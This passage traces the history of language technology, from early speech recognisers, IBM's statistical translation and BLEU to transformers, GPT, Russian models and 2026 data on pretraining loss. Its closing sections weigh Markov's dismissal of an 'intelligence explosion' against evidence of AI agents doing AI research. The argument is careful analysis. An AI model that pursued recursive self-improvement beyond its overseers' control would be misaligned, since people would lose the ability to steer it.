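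Tampel writes that the method recognised 100 to 300 words with 90–98% accuracy in ideal conditions and with a familiar speaker. V. M. Velichko and N. G. Zagoruyko soon developed the same method independently in the Soviet Union. Tampel dates the Western version ten years after Vintsyuk's, but the Japanese researchers Hiroaki Sakoe and Seibi Chiba presented their version in 1971.

Tampel calls the method's main weakness "hieroglyphic". The method treats each word as a single shape that shares no parts with other words, so a larger vocabulary needs new recordings of every word. Even with those recordings, the program confuses words once the vocabulary exceeds a few hundred. The method also doesn't work on continuous speech, where nothing marks the end of a word.

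### The American speech programme, 1971–76

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began a five-year programme on continuous speech. Its goal, set at the start, was a system that by 1976 could understand sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, spoken by many cooperative people in a quiet room, and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences. The sentences could follow a highly artificial grammar and deal with one narrow task.

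Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay-II had separate programs for syllables, words and grammar, which posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard". One test question, put to a database of research papers, was "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" From the sound, Hearsay-II first proposed 90 words, of which only four were right. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and the sound ruled out 277 of these. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" matched the sound better than "any", and the system recognized the question correctly only by comparing longer stretches of the sentence.

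Harpy, built by Bruce Lowerre at the same university, did most of its computing in advance. A program took 13 hours to combine the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the way sounds change between words into one network of 15,000 points. Each path through the network represented the sounds of one permitted sentence. Harpy followed the paths from left to right and dropped those that scored well below the best one. Speech recognisers and translation programs still use this method, called beam search.

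Harpy met the targets in 1976, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and errors of meaning in about 5% of sentences. The grammar made this much easier because, unlike the language of an office memo, it was restricted to 1.7% of all possible word pairs, or about 17 words after any given word.

### Hidden Markov models at IBM

IBM had a commercial reason for taking up speech recognition. Jelinek recalls that its managers worried customers would one day have all the computing power they wanted, and that someone suggested speech recognition would require much more of it. IBM's speech group started in 1972. Few of its members knew anything about speech, and its three linguists later returned to their old department.

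The group's acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which describes a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each part of a sound. Every hundredth of a second, the model produces one of 200 symbols that stand for types of sound, then either stays in its state or moves to the next. Each state has its own probabilities of producing each symbol and of moving on. The model is called "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the symbols and has to infer the states.

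This allows for differences in speaking speed. If the model has a 0.9 chance of staying in the "s" state of "see" at each step (an invented figure), it stays there for ten steps on average, or a tenth of a second. When a speaker draws out the sound, the model stays in the state longer, though longer stays are less probable. Tampel points out that the resulting distribution of durations doesn't match real speech, and later systems changed it.

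Unlike Vintsyuk's templates, the models can share parts. A program estimates the probabilities for each speech sound from many recordings, then combines the sound models to form any word in a pronunciation dictionary. Since neighbouring sounds affect each other, IBM gave each sound a separate model for every combination of preceding and following sounds. Fifty sounds would need 125,000 models, far too many to train on the available recordings, so the group merged similar ones.

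The recogniser again uses dynamic programming to find the best path through the states, this time choosing the path with the highest probability rather than the smallest difference. Newer neural recognisers use the same technique, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2026).

James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had independently built a recogniser called Dragon on hidden Markov models. Jelinek, who later hired him, calls Dragon clearly the best system of the ARPA years. That is a minority view, because Harpy met ARPA's targets. However, Harpy's single network came from Dragon.

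The IBM group wanted to base its language model on English grammar. The linguist Stan Petrick told his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but he never produced one, and the group settled for trigrams. Later they tried adding parts of speech, which didn't help, and decision trees, which helped too little to justify the added complexity. By 1984 the resulting system, Tangora, took dictation in close to real time, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Users had to pause after each word and train the system on their own voice.

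### Results and money in the 1970s

Sergey Markov objects to calling these same years an AI winter mainly because of the results they produced. He told Наука и инновации that, besides the speech and dialogue work at SRI, there were serious advances in optical character recognition, which he linked to SRI's earlier MINOS programme.

SRI is not the best example for speech recognition. *The SRI speech understanding system* (Walker, 1975) describes a system in which a parser predicted the next words of a sentence and small programs checked each prediction against the sound. The system never became fully operational with a large vocabulary, and SRI tested some of its search strategies on a simulated word recogniser. Carnegie Mellon and IBM had better results. SRI is a better example for dialogue, where Barbara Grosz studied how people working together on a task know what "it" or "the bolt" refers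 to. With Harpy and hidden Markov models added to the list, Markov is right that the decade was productive.

The word "winter" is more accurate for funding. John Pierce, who chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, also attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter, and Bell Laboratories stopped its own work on it for a time. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep cuts in AI research. ARPA ended its speech programme in 1976, though Harpy had met the targets, and didn't start another until 1984.

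IBM paid for its own research, and Vintsyuk worked at a state institute in Kyiv, so neither depended on ARPA. Their results show that the field survived the cuts, but not whether the cuts did harm, because nobody knows what the cancelled projects would have found. Markov makes a similar distinction about the present boom, telling the magazine that a market correction in some areas is possible and probably inevitable, but that he doubts progress itself will stop.

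### Word error rate and neural recognisers

Researchers grade speech recognisers by word error rate. They line up the system's output with a correct transcript, count the words the system substituted, deleted or inserted, and divide the total by the number of words in the transcript. If the speaker says "it is hard to recognise speech" and the system prints "it is hard to wreck a nice beach", it has substituted two words and inserted two, so the error rate is 4/6, or 67%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough words.

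The measure gives every word the same weight, so missing "not" counts no more than missing "the". It also overstates errors in Russian, because a wrong case ending makes the whole word count as wrong even if a reader would hardly notice.

Twenty years after the ARPA programme, machines still recognised speech far less accurately than people did. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the two on six collections of speech. Even on clear recordings of people reading aloud, the machines often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners.

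Much of the later progress came from using a neural network for the part of the hidden Markov model that matches sounds to states. The network takes a stretch of sound and estimates which state each slice belongs to. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported in 2011 that this cut the error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016, Wayne Xiong and colleagues, also at Microsoft, had reached 5.8% on a standard set of such conversations, on which professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9%. Xiong's team called this human parity, though the result applied only to that kind of recording.

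Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model and used a single network trained to convert sound to text. Some now include a large language model, an approach that Kipyatkova, Dolgushina and Kagirova (2026) review in Russian. An example is Canary-Qwen, which NVIDIA released in 2025. Its error rate is about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recordings of meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone.

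Russian speech recognition took longer to develop. In *Распознавание русской речи* ("Recognition of Russian Speech"), Khitrov (2008) complained that after decades of promises and demonstrations there was still no commercially viable product on the market. In 2015, Tampel counted the Russian dictation program Voco among those with an acceptable level of errors. In 2025, Aleksandr Kutsakov and colleagues presented GigaAM, a family of speech models from Sber, and reported that their Russian recogniser outperformed Whisper-large-v3, a widely used multilingual model from OpenAI, by 50%.

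### How IBM's translation models learned

IBM's speech group turned to translation in 1987 and reused its speech recognition formula with different variables. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(E) × P(F | E). It treats the French sentence as an English one that has been distorted by a noisy channel. P(F | E) only has to measure how well the content matches, because P(E), the same kind of trigram model as in speech recognition, gives a higher probability to fluent English.

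To estimate P(F | E), the group needed a large body of text in both languages, so it used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French. The proceedings show which sentences correspond, but not which words. The group therefore had a program work out the word alignments by repeated guessing, a method Peter Brown and colleagues described in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993).

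Take a corpus of just two sentence pairs, "the house" / *la maison* and "the flower" / *la fleur*. At first the program assumes that any English word is equally likely to produce any of the three French words. It then repeats two steps:

1. It divides each French word among the English words of the paired sentence, in proportion to the current probabilities. In the first round, half of *la* goes to "the" and half to "house".
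2. It adds up these shares over the whole corpus and calculates new probabilities from the totals.

"The" receives a share of *la* from both pairs, but a share of *maison* from only one, so its link with *la* grows stronger. Once "the" is the likely source of *la*, the model increasingly matches *maison* with "house".

| Probability that | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
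| "the" produces *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "the" produces *maison* | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "house" produces *maison* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| "house" produces *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

With more rounds, the correct pairs approach 1. Nobody has given the program a dictionary, and it has in effect made one.

This is the simplest of five models. It ignores word order, so the later ones add probabilities for where a word moves and for how many French words an English word produces. "Not", for instance, usually becomes both *ne* and *pas*.

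When the group sent its first results to a leading conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". No one in the group spoke French when the project began. Several took a two-week crash course in New York, but the method did not depend on it.

Statistical translation later moved from single words to short phrases, which preserve idioms and local word order. Google Translate worked this way from 2006. Because such a model looks at a few words at a time, it has trouble with Russian word order, in which the subject can come last. The survey *Машинный перевод вчера и сегодня* ("Machine Translation Yesterday and Today") gives the example *Pishet vam pis'mo sem'ya Dar'i* ("Darya's family is writing you a letter"), which begins with the verb. According to the same survey, Google also used English as an intermediate language until 2016, so a translation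 from Russian to French could lose the difference between the familiar and polite "you", which both languages have and English lacks.

### BLEU

Developers of statistical systems needed to test every small change, and human judges were too slow. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced an automatic score in *BLEU* (2002). It compares a program's output with one or more human translations and works out what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four also occur in them. With p₁ to p₄ for these shares, the score is:

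BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for output shorter than the human translation. Without it, a program could score well by printing only the few words most likely to be correct. If the output has c words and the human translation has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c < r and 1 otherwise.

BLEU scores a translation by the wording it shares with a human translation, so a wrong translation can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the human translation is "The minister did not sign the agreement on Friday". The output "The minister did sign the agreement on Friday" reverses the meaning, but it matches on all 8 words, 6 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 sequences of four. After a penalty for being one word shorter, it scores about 0.61. "On Friday the minister left the agreement unsigned" is correct but scores zero, because it shares no sequence of three words with the human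 translation.

Papineni and colleagues designed the score for whole collections of text, where such accidents partly cancel out unless one kind of system consistently words things differently from the human translators. Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU underrated a rule-based system compared with statistical ones that human judges did not rate higher. The statistical systems had learned their phrasing from human translations, and many of their developers had tuned them to raise their BLEU scores.

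## Neural language models: from recurrent networks to transformers and GPT

An n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols, so it can't use frequent examples of "the cat slept on the sofa" in its training text to predict "the kitten slept on the couch". Smoothing gives the second sentence some probability, but only based on how common its shorter pieces are. The neural networks that replaced n-grams corrected this fault first.

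### Word vectors

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal published *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* in 2003. Their network represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers. It uses the vectors of the last few words to calculate a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the network. "Cat" and "kitten" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors end up close together, and most of what the network learns about one applies to the other.

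Bengio's group measured the gain by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. On a million words of American English, the network's perplexity was 252, about 19% lower than the best n-gram model's 312.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google simplified the method enough to learn vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Some relations between words corresponded to directions in the vector space. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", though one of the three input words is often nearer, so the usual search excludes them. Each word still had only one vector, so Bar-Hillel's "pen" had the same vector whether it meant a playpen or a writing tool.

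### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Bengio's network had a fixed window of a few words, as n-grams do. A recurrent network reads a text step by step and carries a summary of what it has read:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector of the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the summary of the words before it, and training sets the numbers in W and U. The function tanh keeps the results between −1 and 1. In principle, the first word of a text can affect the prediction of the hundredth.

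In practice such networks learned little from distant words. Training traces each error back through the steps to find out which numbers to change, and the signal is multiplied by some factor at every step. If the factor is 0.9, only 0.5% of the signal is left after 50 steps. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in 1991, and in 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution, long short-term memory (LSTM). In its later standard form, the network has a separate memory c:

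cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

At each step, the network calculates the gates f and i, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and gate i sets how much of the new content g to add. If f stays at 0.99, about 60% of the signal survives 50 steps. An LSTM reading "The keys to the cabinet in the hall" can therefore keep a record that the subject is plural until it reaches the verb.

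### Translation with one network

Statistical translation systems used separate components to match phrases, reorder words and judge fluency, and developers tuned the balance between them afterwards. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google replaced these components with two connected LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the English sentence into a summary, and the decoder produces the French translation from that summary one word at a time. Training on pairs of sentences adjusts both networks together in response to each error.

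They tested the networks on the English–French news collection from the 2014 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. An average of five such networks had a BLEU score of 34.8 (researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100), against 33.3 for a phrase-based statistical system. Feeding in the English sentence backwards, which put its first words next to the first French ones, raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. The size of the gain shows that the distance between corresponding words was still a problem for LSTMs.

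### Attention

The summary in Sutskever's system was 8,000 numbers long whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this limit, also in 2014, by keeping the encoder's state at every word. Before writing each French word, their decoder calculates a weight for each English word and takes the weighted average of the states. The weights serve a similar purpose to the word alignments in IBM's models, but the decoder recalculates them for each sentence.

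On the same test set, attention raised the score of an otherwise similar network from 17.8 to 26.8. Both scores are low partly because the networks' vocabularies were limited to 30,000 words in each language, and they could not output any others. Later systems split rare words into smaller pieces. Researchers call both the whole words and the pieces tokens.

### The transformer

An LSTM can't process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, which leaves most of a modern chip's thousands of arithmetic units idle during training. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, got rid of the steps in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In their transformer, every word draws information directly from the other words through attention, and the network does this for all positions in a training text at once:

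Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one word's query with another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. Dividing the scores by √d beforehand keeps them from growing so large that one word gets almost all the weight.

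This example looks at "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and only three of the other words. The scores and values are invented, but d is 64, as in the original model, so √d is 8.

| Word | Score | Divided by 8 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trophy | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| suitcase | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| fit | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

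The new vector for "it" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). Most of its information comes from "trophy", which suggests translating "it" into French as *il* rather than *elle*. "Pen" likewise gets a different vector in each sentence.

The original transformer ran eight attention calculations in parallel in each of six layers. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network adds a code for each word's position. When the network is trained to generate text, a mask hides the words that come later.

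| System | BLEU, English–French, WMT 2014 |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based statistical system | 33.3 |
| Five LSTMs (2014) | 34.8 |
| Transformer (2017) | 41.8 |

The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier result. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, a fraction of the computation used to train the strongest competing models.

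### GPT and next-word prediction

Most language programs still needed labelled examples for each task. OpenAI's first GPT model (2018), by Alec Radford and colleagues, was a transformer trained to predict the next word in about 7,000 books, then briefly trained again for each task. It beat systems designed for specific tasks on 9 of 12 tasks.

Next-word prediction works as a general method because many tasks can be written as unfinished text. Continuing "The capital of Norway is" requires knowing geography, "34957 + 70764 =" requires arithmetic, and "The French for 'house' is" requires translation. Nobody has to label the text, since the next word is the right answer.

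GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and could do some tasks without the second round of training. When its developers put "TL;DR:" after an article, it wrote a rough summary. It also translated French into English with a poor BLEU score of 11.5, though its training text contained only about ten megabytes of French because OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages.

Tom Brown and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to those parameters. Its French-to-English translation score was 21.2 with only an instruction, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with more. Most of the gain came from the first example, which suggests that examples mainly show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Arithmetic is harder to explain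 that way. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, though under 1% of the three-digit test sums appeared in its training text. With five-digit numbers, it was right less than 10% of the time. It was no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

A model trained only to continue text may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI used people's ratings to decide which answers to reward before it released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers also trained later "reasoning" models on problems whose answers a program can check.

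### The Russian models

Markov took part in this history himself, as one of thirteen co-authors of *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024. The paper describes 13 models that the team had released over several years, with between 42 million and 1.74 billion parameters. The models were trained on Wikipedia, news, books, web pages and subtitles, in collections from 30 to 450 gigabytes.

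Some of the models, such as ruBERT, process text without generating it and learn by filling in hidden words. The ruGPT-3 models learn to predict the next word. The largest in the paper has 760 million parameters and took 16 days to train on 128 GPUs. FRED-T5 has both an encoder and a decoder and learns to restore damaged text.

The largest FRED-T5 model scored 75.2 on Russian SuperGLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, compared with 81.1 for people. It beat people on one reading test, 91.7 to 80.6. On the benchmark's Winograd sentences, however, it scored 66.9 against 84.0 for people. Nearly every other model in the comparison also scored exactly 66.9, probably because they all gave the more common answer every time. The automatic score for text simplification can mislead, as BLEU can. Returning the sentence unchanged scored 43.90, almost the same as the best model's 43.95.

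GigaChat is much larger. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes an open version that uses about 3.3 billion of its 20 billion parameters for any one token. Each layer of this "mixture of experts" model contains 64 small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The GigaChat team reports that this design doubled training speed compared with an ordinary model of 8 billion parameters.

The team trained the open model on 9.5 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as were used for ruGPT-3. About 64% of the web text was English and 26% Russian. The team also made a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that Russian words would break into fewer pieces.

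| Model | Score on MERA, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.852 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 |
| GigaChat, open version | 0.512 |

GigaChat 2 MAX, which Sber did not release openly, came close to the leading foreign models on the Russian benchmark that Markov helped create. The open version scored 0.675 on factual questions in Russian, compared with 0.373 for a Qwen 2.5 model from China. It scored far lower than the same model on writing code, at 0.329 against 0.854, so the team's claim that it matches the best open models of similar size holds for only some tasks.

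### Markov on the limits of transformers

In the December 2025 interview with Наука и инновации, Markov said the transformer's main technical weakness is that the computation required for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. The model computes a score for each token against every other, so 1,000 tokens require a million scores and 10,000 require a hundred million. When the GigaChat team extended its model from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, a 16-fold increase, the number of scores grew 256-fold.

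Newer recurrent designs such as RetNet, RWKV and Mamba avoid this by carrying a fixed-size summary. Markov said that none had yet shown a radical advantage over transformers across a wide range of tasks, though they work noticeably better in some cases. This is expected, since a fixed-size summary brings back the bottleneck that attention removed. He declined to predict whether recurrent designs would take over within five years and thought an updated transformer block might replace the classic one. Some developers already combine recurrent and transformer designs, as AI21 Labs did in Jamba (2024), which has both Mamba and attention layers.

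He was also sceptical of charts that show the number of parameters rising exponentially, because a huge model does badly if it trains too briefly or on too little text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had shown this in 2022, when their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat a model four times its size by training on over four times as much text.

Markov expects the returns from adding data and computing power to shrink gradually, while models keep improving by other means. He argues that digitised text grows more slowly than computing power and that energy supply can't keep pace with training budgets. To get more from the same text, he suggests synthetic data, a better order of training examples and models that learn by removing noise, as FRED-T5 does. The pressure on data is already visible in GigaChat, whose developers had 230 billion tokens of program code and went through them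 between five and six times.

### What the 2026 loss data say about returns

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements relevant to this claim in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They show "pretraining loss", a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47%. This is Shannon's measure of how predictable a text is, with a network in place of his human guessers.

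According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

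So pretraining was still improving models when Markov spoke. But his claim was about the return on each added unit of data or computing power, and OpenAI's chart shows loss against dates. Testing his claim would require the chart Raschka asks for, with training computation on the horizontal axis. Published curves of that kind do show shrinking returns. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times the computation cut loss by only about 11%, so another 11% cut would take a hundred times the original computation.

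Better methods can outweigh this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Improvements may differ at the largest scale, but Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than people tend to assume. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Both fit Markov's view that progress would come increasingly from using data better.

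The curve itself is also open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss unless corrected for. The set consists of code, so a model trained on more code would also score better without improving equally at everything else.

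Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's falling loss curve in reply to Pachocki. The gains that loss misses are large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, respectively. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others on three of four measures. Those three mostly covered mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

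### The intelligence explosion

Markov is much more definite about the "intelligence explosion", in which each version of an AI system builds a better one faster, until the systems far surpass people. He told Наука и инновации that this could not happen for objective reasons and called it "slightly unscientific fiction". He listed barriers that could not be overcome without revising all of physics, including Bremermann's limit, which caps how fast matter can compute; Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit; and the number of steps that some problems require.

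These limits are real but too distant to settle the matter. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic operation, over 200 million times as much. Each operation involves many bits, so the gap is smaller than that, but it would still be enormous at thousands of bits per operation. Markov himself notes that the brain runs on 20 watts. Problems that need impossibly many steps are just as hard for human researchers, and an AI doesn't have to solve them to do research better than people. Physical limits would eventually stop self-improvement, but perhaps only far above human ability.

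His points about energy and data are stronger, because they apply now. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for training runs on a limited number of chips. The best reply is that it could use those chips more efficiently, as human researchers did in the years that Patel and Han studied. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could most likely build smarter systems even if companies agreed to stop lowering their pretraining loss. This is a judgement, but it describes a route that shrinking returns from data and computing power would not block.

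AI already does part of the work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and its coding agent contributed to pretraining research, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Outsiders can't easily establish how much this speeds up research as a whole. When METR examined this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

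The loss data alone can't establish an explosion, because the line could have steepened for other reasons. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas self-improvement should make it fall faster with each new generation of models. Less than a year of data after the bend is too little to distinguish these explanations or to support Markov's word "unrealisable".
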